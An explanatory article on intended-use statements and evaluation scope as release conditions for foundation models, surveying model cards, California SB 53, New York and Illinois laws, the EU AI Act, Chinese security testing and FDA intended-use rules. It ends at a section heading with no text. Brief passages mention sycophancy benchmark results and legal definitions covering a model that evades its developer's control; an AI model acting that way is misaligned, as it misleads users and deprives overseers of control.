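# Intended-use statements and evaluation scope as conditions for releasing foundation models

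## What intended-use statements and evaluation scope mean

An intended-use statement is a developer's account of the tasks, users and circumstances its AI model is suitable for. Evaluation scope is the range of tasks, users, languages and circumstances that the model's tests cover. Some laws and proposals let a developer release a large general-purpose model only after it has published an intended-use statement. Some also ask for evidence from tests, which makes evaluation scope matter as well.

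Intended-use statements and evaluation scope belong together because a test result supports claims only about conditions like those tested. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of tax questions in English. That is good evidence about how it will do on similar English questions, weak evidence about tax questions in Polish, and almost no evidence about drafting a lease. Developers sell the same model for all of these uses and for many others that nobody has tested.

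Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, and an agent is a model that works through a task step by step, using software as it goes. The benchmarks' 72,342 tasks clustered in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples the team classified and legal work 0.3%, although the team estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Employment is only a rough measure of what people ask of models, and developers also run tests they never publish. The true gap between tests and uses may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest, though it is unlikely to be small.

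Even for the kind of task that a benchmark covers, a score can mean two things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes them in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If a model gets 160 of 200 questions right on a single run, its benchmark accuracy is 80%. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, that 80% has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number, here 0.4/√200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

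More questions of the same kind will narrow that interval, but they will not show that the result holds for another language or another type of user. That requires a reason to think the new circumstances resemble the old ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point using validity theory, the part of psychological testing that deals with which conclusions a score supports. A high score on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, is evidence of progress on image classification in general only under further conditions, which the score itself does not establish.

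### The terms

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term **foundation model** for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others can adapt to many different tasks. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, given only a written instruction. They chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on.

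**Release** means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The route affects how well the developer can predict and control the model's use. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) discusses a research group with a new chat model. The group can hardly guess how many people will use the model if it publishes the weights, but with a small demonstration on a website it can admit a few hundred adults and shut the page when something goes wrong.

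A **model** is only one part of the **system** that people use. A chat product adds hidden instructions, filters, web search, memory and a user interface, and any of these can change the answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the programming interface (API), which software developers use, and the chat website, which ordinary customers use. They tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks, with personalization off and web search disabled or discouraged. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

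Some individual differences were much larger than the average. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user regardless of who is right, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). The team also added publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests, which left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. A serious caveat is that the companies do not disclose which version of a model answers on the website, so some of the difference may come from the model itself rather than the product built around it. In either case, people who rely on API test scores cannot assume that they apply to the website.

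An **intended use** is one the developer says the model is suitable for, by the users and in the circumstances it has in mind. A **foreseeable use** is one the developer can reasonably expect, whether or not it wants that use. An **excluded use** is one the developer says the model is unsuitable for, or forbids. In the case Dinan and colleagues describe, the research group publishes its weights with the intended use of letting other academics reproduce the work. The group can also imagine somebody building a commercial product on the weights, so that use is foreseeable. If the group adopts a licence against commercial products, the use is also excluded.

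A developer can foresee a use and still exclude it. Important uses often fall into this group, because a developer has little reason to exclude a use it doesn't expect anyone to try. A list of intended uses alone is therefore a poor guide to what needs testing. A product that a research group would rather not see built on its model may reach far more people than the academic work the group hoped for.

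If a developer announces that its model supports 60 languages but tests it in only 12, the **evaluation scope** is 12 languages. For this reason, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, calls for developers to list the languages they tested. Language is one example of a **test condition**, a circumstance that a tester can vary; others include wording and access to tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, advises testers in *Best Practice* (2026) to define what they are measuring before they start and to say which aspects they leave out, because the definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. The network also asks for external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions.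 For a customer-service application, that means testing with prompts and exchanges that resemble those of actual customers.

### Model cards, and the models they were made for

Both requirements are older than the laws. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a document of one or two pages. Its "Intended Use" section lists the primary uses, the primary users and the uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope entry is modeled on warning labels on food and toys. A typical example is a notice that a classifier is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

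Mitchell and colleagues also proposed that developers break test results down by the factors that might affect them: groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, such as cameras, and the environment. Developers should also test combinations of factors, since a model may perform acceptably for women and for older people but poorly for older women. The choice of groups depends on the intended use. Under the proposal, a developer should state which factors are relevant, which ones it tested, and why the two lists differ, if they do.

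"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses a smile detector for photographs as its worked example. The card lists the intended uses as fun applications, finding smiling photos and providing details for people who are blind. It excludes emotion detection because the people who labelled the training photos judged whether faces were smiling, not what people felt. The card names gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but reports results only for gender and age because the public photo collection has no labels for the other factors. When the detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Even for a model with one task and two possible answers, the tests did not fully cover the intended uses. The test photographs were all of celebrities, which suits a proof of concept but gives little indication of how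 the detector will handle a blind user's family snapshots.

A second card, for a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, shows why such a document needs a version number. The classifier's first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The card also excludes fully automated moderation. This leaves the classifier's task unchanged but restricts its intended use to settings where a human moderator reads the scores.

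General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well. The developer of a smile detector chooses the task before training, so it can simply write down that task as the intended use. A foundation model is trained first, and people find most of its uses later. Bommasani and colleagues call these models "unfinished intermediate objects", which another organisation may adapt for purposes that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues had left developers free to define uses as broadly or narrowly as they liked. That freedom does little harm when the broadest accurate description is "labelling images", but a statement such as "assisting with writing, analysis and programming" rules out almost nothing, and no finite set of tests could cover it.

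Breaking down results also involves many more combinations. Two genders and two age groups make four, while twenty tasks in ten languages for three kinds of user, each with and without web search, make 1,200. Testing each combination with 200 questions would take 240,000 questions. Many of the answers would be free text with no label to check against, so someone would have to decide what counts as good. Developers therefore have to choose what to test and justify that choice.

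Bommasani and colleagues suggested stand-in measures for a representative set of possible later uses and a commitment to document them, citing the model card as the precedent. They did not settle who decides which uses are representative, which is much of the difficulty. Dhar and colleagues find that the original model card template does not tell a developer how to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and measure, and that it has no dedicated place for safety tests.

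Developers in this field commonly use three names for documents, and do not always distinguish between them. A **model card**, as described above, covers a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Many model cards are now much longer than two pages.

A **system card** describes a model together with its safeguards and product setting, and usually reports safety tests. The name distinguishes the system from the model, though a system card may include results the developer obtained from the model alone.

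A **usage policy**, or acceptable use policy, contains the developer's binding rules on what users may not do with the model. Following these rules is a condition of access, whereas a model card describes the model. A developer can forbid something the model does very well, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails, and permit something it does badly.

### Three strengths of release condition

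Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a developer would already have reviewed the model and judged that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it with a model card. They did not propose the card as a condition of release. Dinan and colleagues came closer to proposing one, with a voluntary framework that takes researchers through intended use, audience, likely effects, testing, policies and transparency before release. They said they did not mean it to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances. A legislature that takes up such ideas has to decide how much a developer must do before release, and the possible requirements differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

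The weakest condition is that the developer **must publish something**. California's SB 53 sets this kind of condition. Before deploying a frontier model, which the law defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California Assembly analysis of the bill called the approach "very light-touch".

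A stronger condition requires the developer to show that what it has done is adequate. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly imposes this condition. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the tests are sound in themselves), external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (repeating the tests gives the same result).

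The strongest condition is that the developer **must obtain permission** before release. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it for a stated medical condition. Mitchell and colleagues note that since 1998 the agency has also required trial results broken down by age, race and gender. The same regulator reviews both the stated use and the scope of the evidence, and can refuse approval. The comparison is limited because a drug has a handful of approved uses, while a foundation model has no natural list of them.

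A developer might offer a tutoring model in 30 languages but test it only in English. Under a duty to publish, it complies by disclosing this. Under a duty to show adequacy, it must give some reason to think the English results hold in the other 29 languages, test those languages, or drop them from the intended-use statement. An authority may challenge its reasoning, perhaps after the release. Under a permission rule, the developer cannot release the model until the authority accepts its case.

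Each step up requires something the one below does not. A duty to publish depends on the developer's candour. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading ones. A duty to show adequacy also requires agreement on how much evidence is enough. A permission requirement needs an authority with the staff to judge that evidence, and it makes the authority answerable for delays in releasing useful models.

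The stronger conditions also give developers a reason to write narrow intended-use statements, since every stated use requires evidence. A developer could declare its model fit for summarizing English business documents while knowing that customers will ask it about their medication. A rule that covers only intended uses encourages this. Extending the rule to foreseeable uses reduces or removes the incentive, but then somebody has to decide what the developer should have foreseen.

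## What developers must state and test before release under current rules

Developers in California, the European Union and China must already state, in some form, what their models are for. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties on 1 January 2027, and US federal agencies ask for comparable documents when they buy language models. The rules differ considerably in whom they cover and who can read the statement, and even more in how much testing must support it.

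### California

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and any later training the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, so a company can cross it by training a smaller model further. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The developer must post its transparency report on its website no later than the moment of release. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists seven items for the report:

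1. the developer's website
2. a way for a person to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages the model supports
5. the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
6. its intended uses
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its uses

The law does not define "intended uses", set a minimum level of detail or require developers to identify the intended users. On a plain reading, a developer could comply by giving a web address, an email address, a date, "English, Spanish and Hindi" as the languages, "text" as the modality, "general assistance with writing, analysis and programming" as the intended uses, and a link to its usage policy. None of these seven items requires the developer to test the model, even in the listed languages.

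The duty applies when a developer makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, whether as a hosted product or as downloadable weights. It does not apply when the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model, so outside testers can start work before the report exists. Developers may publish the statement and release the model at the same time, so nobody outside the company is guaranteed a chance to read the statement before the public can use the model.

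Large frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also write and follow a frontier AI framework. This public document describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each of their transparency reports must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework.

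The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

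The law does not require a developer to connect the intended uses it states to the tests it reports. A single report may therefore name tutoring and customer service as intended uses and then describe tests of the model's answers to questions about pathogens.

*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests, even for catastrophic risks, so it is unclear how much testing compliance requires. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 found that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but it chooses the thresholds and methods itself.

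A developer may put all seven items in a larger document, and the law lists system cards and model cards as examples. Developers then don't have to write the same thing twice, but readers may have to find the items in a document organized for another purpose.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their framework. An exaggerated intended-use statement falls outside that ban unless it also misleads people about catastrophic risk. Other laws, such as those on deceptive advertising, may still apply.

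### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats almost word for word California's seven items, its risk summaries for large developers and its clause on cards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York and California rules differ mostly in their details. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes duties only for frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, but California has no such exemption.

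A more important difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could conceivably use this power to ask for more specific intended-use statements, or for the test coverage behind them, but the Act does not oblige it to.

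The Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Act has the same seven items and the same four risk summaries, but it also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. This should help anyone comparing many reports, although the Act sets no common list of fields, so two summaries may have little in common.

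Illinois will require the transparency report from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, but will not require a framework or independent audits until 1 January 2028. During 2027, developers will therefore have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will probably matter little in practice, since California already requires large developers to have one.

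New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a permission requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. New York had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people as the contents of the statement. A developer can therefore be barred from operating for failing to name its owners, but not for giving a vague account of what its model is for. Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure, because the fines for failing to publish a report apply only to large ones.

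### European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than the state laws. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties on these models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

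Two annexes to the EU AI Act set out what the developer must document. Annex XI covers the technical file that the developer must keep and give to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XII covers what the developer must give to downstream developers who build the model into their own products. Neither annex requires publication, so the public may learn less about a model's intended uses under the EU rules than under California's.

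Both annexes require developers to say somewhat more about uses. Developers must state the tasks the model is intended to perform, the type and nature of the AI systems into which others can integrate it, and the usage policies that apply. The description of those systems covers some circumstances of use that the American laws leave out, such as whether a person checks the output.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* calls for information on the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including its type and provenance. It does not list test scores. A company that builds an appointment-booking tool on the model may therefore learn what kind of data the developer tested it on, but not how well it performed.

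Most developers can record this information on the Model Documentation Form, which is part of the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. In the field for intended uses, a developer can describe either intended or restricted uses, and the recommended length is about 200 words. A developer could therefore list only restricted uses there, but it would still have to describe the kinds of system the model suits in a separate field. California requires developers to state both intended uses and restrictions, as separate items.

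The form has no field for test results, although Article 53 of the Act requires the technical file for every general-purpose model to include the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". The part of Annex XI that applies to all such models does not list results or indicate which evaluations to run. A cautious developer will keep its results on file anyway, but neither the article nor the annex specifies how many languages or tasks those results should cover.

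Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and usage. A developer that wants the exemption must therefore still publish some information about use, though in less detail than the annexes require. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

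**Systemic risk** is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights, that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For these models, Article 55 requires the developer to run evaluations using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. A further part of Annex XI requires the technical file to include evaluation results, along with the criteria, the measures and the method for identifying limitations.

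The code's safety chapter makes these duties more specific. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. When the model reaches the market, they report to the AI Office, and the report includes how they expect people to use the model. To meet the code's requirement for external validity, testers are supposed to give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in use. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to making developers match their test conditions to the model's expected use, but it applies only to tests of systemic risk.

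The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026. Much of the discussion concerned delays, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the changes neither suspend nor defer the duties on general-purpose models. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, alters Annexes I and VIII and adds Annex XIV, but leaves Annexes XI and XII unchanged. As of December 2026, the documentation and systemic-risk duties therefore apply, and since August the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore them.

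Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has banned companies from putting on the EU market an AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not intended for this if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Leaving such material out of the intended-use statement therefore does not protect the company. According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce it, which would be hard to show without tests.

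### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover companies that offer text, image, audio or video generation to the public in mainland China, through their own product or a programming interface. They apply regardless of how much computing went into the model. Article 10 requires the company to specify and publish the users, occasions and uses for which its service is suitable.

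The Measures go further than the American laws in one respect, because they require the statement to include suitable users and occasions. They do not specify how detailed it must be, so a company could presumably name the general public and everyday situations.

China's testing rules are much more specific. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice include most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment. The country's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and still uses question banks and pass rates.

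The 2024 document lists 31 security risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. It prescribes three sets of test questions:

- A general bank of at least 2,000 questions covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
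- A bank of at least 500 questions covers requests the model should refuse. Assessors draw at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- Another bank of at least 500 covers questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, or gender and health. Assessors again draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

A service can therefore pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers in the first sample of 1,000 and answers 15 forbidden requests in the second sample of 300. The limit on refusals is sensible because without it, a company could pass the second test with a model that refuses anything remotely political and is of little use to a student writing about the Qing dynasty.

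These are the most exact testing requirements in any of the rules, but they cover a broad range of unwanted content and do not vary with the uses the company has published under Article 10. A translation service and a homework helper must meet the same minimum numbers, although the group on sensitive services does cover whether answers are accurate and useful. Because the pass rates are averages over mixed samples, a service could also do badly on one rare but serious risk and still reach 90% overall.

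### US federal purchasing

The US government has no general rule that developers must state a model's uses before release, but it does set conditions on the models it buys. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told federal agencies in memorandum M-26-04 what to obtain when they buy a large language model. The memorandum implements a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

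A vendor selling to an agency must supply at least its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for end users; and a way for those users to give feedback. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures accordingly. A developer that declines to provide the documents can still release its model to everyone else.

The memorandum does not require a separate intended-use statement or a fixed set of tests. Many model cards contain an intended-use statement, but some contain little beyond a description of training and a page of benchmark scores, and the usage policy states only what the vendor forbids. Agencies that need more detail may ask for evaluation results, including tests for bias, so what an agency asks for is likely to depend on what it is buying. An agency that wants to summarize veterans' medical records has a reason to ask for evidence on that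 task and a contract through which to ask, unlike a member of the public reading a transparency report.

### How far the testing duties go

Most of these rules require developers to state uses, but few prescribe how broadly to test, and the compulsory tests concentrate on severe risks or prohibited content. However, developers can list restrictions instead of intended uses on the EU form, and they can satisfy the US memorandum without stating what a model is for. None of these rules specifies how detailed a statement of intended use must be.

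The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are the main exception to this pattern, because they come close to legally requiring that evaluation scope match intended use. They cover products for listed sensitive purposes, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The provider must test the system before it reaches the market, using measures and thresholds appropriate to its intended purpose. The test data must also reflect the places, people and circumstances in which customers will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. These requirements apply to the finished system rather than the foundation model underneath, and the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products.

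There is a reasonable case for concentrating compulsory tests on severe risks. Legislators can list the few disasters they want to prevent, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Refunds and software updates also can't undo the harm from a weapon built with a model's help, whereas a business that buys a poor translation model can notice the errors and switch.

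That argument is most convincing when the buyer is the one harmed by mistakes. It is much less convincing when a landlord, an insurer or a school buys the product and somebody else receives the wrong answer. That person cannot switch supplier and may never find out that the developer tested the model only in another language. Sector-specific laws may protect them in some cases, but the release rules mostly do not, because they let a developer state a use for which it has no evidence.

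| Rule | Who must comply | What they must state about uses | What they must test | Who sees it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Intended uses and general restrictions | No specific tests; large developers summarize catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | At or before release; in force since 1 January 2026 |
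| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York; academic research exempt | As in California | As in California | The public | At or before release, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | The public | At or before release, from 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
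| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Companies placing them on the EU market; qualifying open-source models exempt | Intended tasks, suitable systems and usage policies; the code's form accepts restricted uses in place of intended ones | No set tests; results belong in the technical file | Downstream developers; authorities on request | When the model enters the market, since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
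| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 operations; no open-source exemption | As above; the code adds expected use | State-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial tests for systemic risks | The AI Office and, on request, national authorities | As above |
| China's 2023 measures and security standard | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Suitable users, occasions and uses | Question banks with pass rates, mainly for prohibited or harmful content | The public sees the uses; the authorities see the assessment | Uses since 15 August 2023; assessment before launch for services that can shape opinion |
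| US purchasing memorandum M-26-04 | Vendors selling large language models to federal agencies | A usage policy and a card; no separate intended-use statement | No set tests; agencies may ask for results | The purchasing agency | At purchase; agency procedures due by March 2026 |

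## How to write an intended-use statement for a general-purpose model

None of the release rules sets a minimum level of detail, so developers have to decide how much to write. A reasonable standard is that an outsider can tell from the statement which evidence to ask for.

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, ask developers to define two things before they test an AI application. The target function is what the application should do with each permitted input. The application domain is the range of inputs it has to handle. A tool for troubleshooting internet connections, for example, does not have to cope with a cake recipe. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, add questions about limits, unintended uses and whether the public could misread the statement. Building on this advice, a statement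 for a general-purpose language model can have eight parts:

| Part | What to state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What goes in, what comes out and what makes an output good | Whether the tests measured this job or an easier one |
| Users | Who operates the model and what they already know | Whether the people in the tests had similar knowledge |
| People affected | Who bears the cost of a mistake, including people who never use the model | Whether the developer measured errors for those people |
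| Setting | The kind of organization, the channel and the pace of work | Whether the test material resembles what arrives there |
| Languages and inputs | Languages, formats and lengths | Which of these have test results |
| Human review | Who checks the output, when, and with what power to change it | Whether the results describe the raw output or the output after review |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can search, read, send or change | Whether the tests gave it the same access, and how much damage a wrong step could do |
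| Known limits | Failures the developer has found and conditions it has not tested | Whether the limits match the failures in the test results |

The task is often harder to describe than it looks. Mock and colleagues point out that even for summaries, it isn't always clear which outputs are correct. A developer that cannot explain what makes a summary good will have trouble testing whether its model writes good ones.

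Users and people affected need separate entries because they are often different people with different knowledge. An experienced caseworker may spot a wrong income limit in a letter, while the family that receives the letter has no reason to doubt the figure.

Someone who knows the model well should write the known limits. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 published models and compared them with the original cards. The generated cards were close to the originals in meaning overall, but less so in sections that call for interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

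### One use at three levels of detail

Suppose a benefits office wants to use a general-purpose text model to draft replies to citizens' questions. The developer's statement could cover this use with the words "text generation". It could be slightly more specific and offer "customer support". A full description might read:

> The model drafts replies to written questions from the public about housing, child and disability benefits. Its users are trained caseworkers at a benefits office. A wrong reply may harm the person who asked and their household. Questions arrive by email or web form, in English, Spanish, Polish, Arabic or Vietnamese, and are at most 1,000 words. The model replies in the language of the question. A caseworker who reads that language compares every draft with the current rules, then edits, sends or discards it. The model can search the office's published rules but cannot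 open case files, send messages or change a claim. It is unsuitable for deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit, calculating payments or answering appeals. It sometimes relies on rules that have since changed, and the developer has not tested it on scanned letters.

| Statement | What it includes | What it excludes | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Text generation" | Any written output, from a poem to a court filing | Images, audio and video | Whether the model produces text |
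| "Customer support" | Replies to the customers of any organization, with or without a person checking them | Fiction, programming and other unrelated work | Accuracy and relevance on support questions in general, with no particular subject or language |
| Full description | Drafts about three kinds of benefit, in five languages, for a caseworker to check | Eligibility decisions, payment calculations, appeals and replies that nobody has reviewed | Accuracy for each benefit and language, how many errors caseworkers catch, and whether the model stays within its permissions |

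"Customer support" leaves out most of what matters in an intended-use statement. A developer could test the model on questions about late parcels and truthfully report good customer-support results. But a wrong answer about housing benefit can leave a family unable to pay its rent, which is far more serious than the afternoon someone loses to a wrong answer about a parcel.

The full description also lets outsiders notice when practice departs from it. If the office starts sending drafts unread during a busy week, anyone who has read the statement can point out that it is using the model outside the stated use. Under either of the shorter versions, sending unread drafts would still fall within the stated use.

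A description this detailed goes out of date when the office adds a sixth language or lets the model open case files. A developer with thousands of business customers also cannot write one for each of them.

### Medical devices and drugs

In US law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends partly on its intended use, so one product may be a device while another that runs on the same foundation model is not. According to the Food and Drug Administration's discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a generative AI tool for training health professionals is probably not a device, but one that analyzes a patient's data and recommends a treatment is.

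A company can't settle a product's intended use through careful wording. The US rule on devices defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). Evidence of that intent can come from the label, advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the way the company distributes it. Since a 2021 revision, the FDA does not need a promotional claim to establish an intended use, according to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021). The FDA takes the same view of drugs.

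Two features of the device rule would work well for foundation models. First, the rule counts advertising and design as evidence of intended use, so a developer that sells a "benefits assistant" could not defend itself with a statement that mentions only text generation. Second, a seller who intends a product for a new use must supply labelling for that use. Similarly, a company that adapts a model for a purpose its developer did not intend would have to write a new statement.

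The rule also contains an exception that is a poor fit for general-purpose models. If a company knows that doctors are using its authorized device for some other purpose, that knowledge alone does not make the purpose an intended use. The exception makes sense when a trained professional oversees how the product is used on a patient, but people who ask a chatbot about their medication usually have no such oversight.

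A stated use does not limit what a generative model produces. The FDA paper describes an app that takes the names of a herb and a drug and reports whether the medical literature records an interaction between them. The agency generally does not enforce its device requirements against such an app because the risk is low. A generative version with the same intended use might also recommend a different combination, which amounts to directing treatment. Similarly, the benefits model might answer a question about income limits by telling a woman that she qualifies, although its statement excludes eligibility decisions. Testers therefore need to check both how well the model performs its stated use and whether it stays within that use.

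### The drug regulator's "context of use"

Drug companies increasingly use AI models to produce evidence about their products. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft, proposes a way to decide how far to trust that evidence. A company would start with the question the model will help answer, then define the **context of use**, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering it.

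The draft gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home. The model's role is to sort participants into two groups, and its scope covers the whole decision because no other evidence is used. For Drug B, a model examines images of vials to check that each contains the right volume. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the model does not decide alone whether a batch leaves the factory.

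The company then rates the risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. For Drug A, both are high, so the risk is high. For Drug B, the consequence is high but the influence is low, so the risk is medium. The higher the risk, the stricter the performance criteria should be.

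This method suits the benefits example because it treats human review as part of the use. The model writes a first draft, and a caseworker decides what to send. The model may still have more influence here than in the Drug B example, where its influence is low because the manufacturer measures the volume afresh. The caseworker starts from a fluent draft that may already have framed the answer, and with 200 drafts to read in an eight-hour day, has less than two and a half minutes for each. The statement should therefore describe what the reviewer does, since "with human oversight" could mean a careful check against the rules or a glance.

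The comparison fails for the foundation model itself because the FDA's method starts from one question, and a developer releasing a general-purpose model has no such question. The draft also excludes AI that companies use only for internal efficiency, such as help with writing a regulatory submission, provided it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Much everyday use of general-purpose models falls into this category.

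### The operational design domain of a self-driving car

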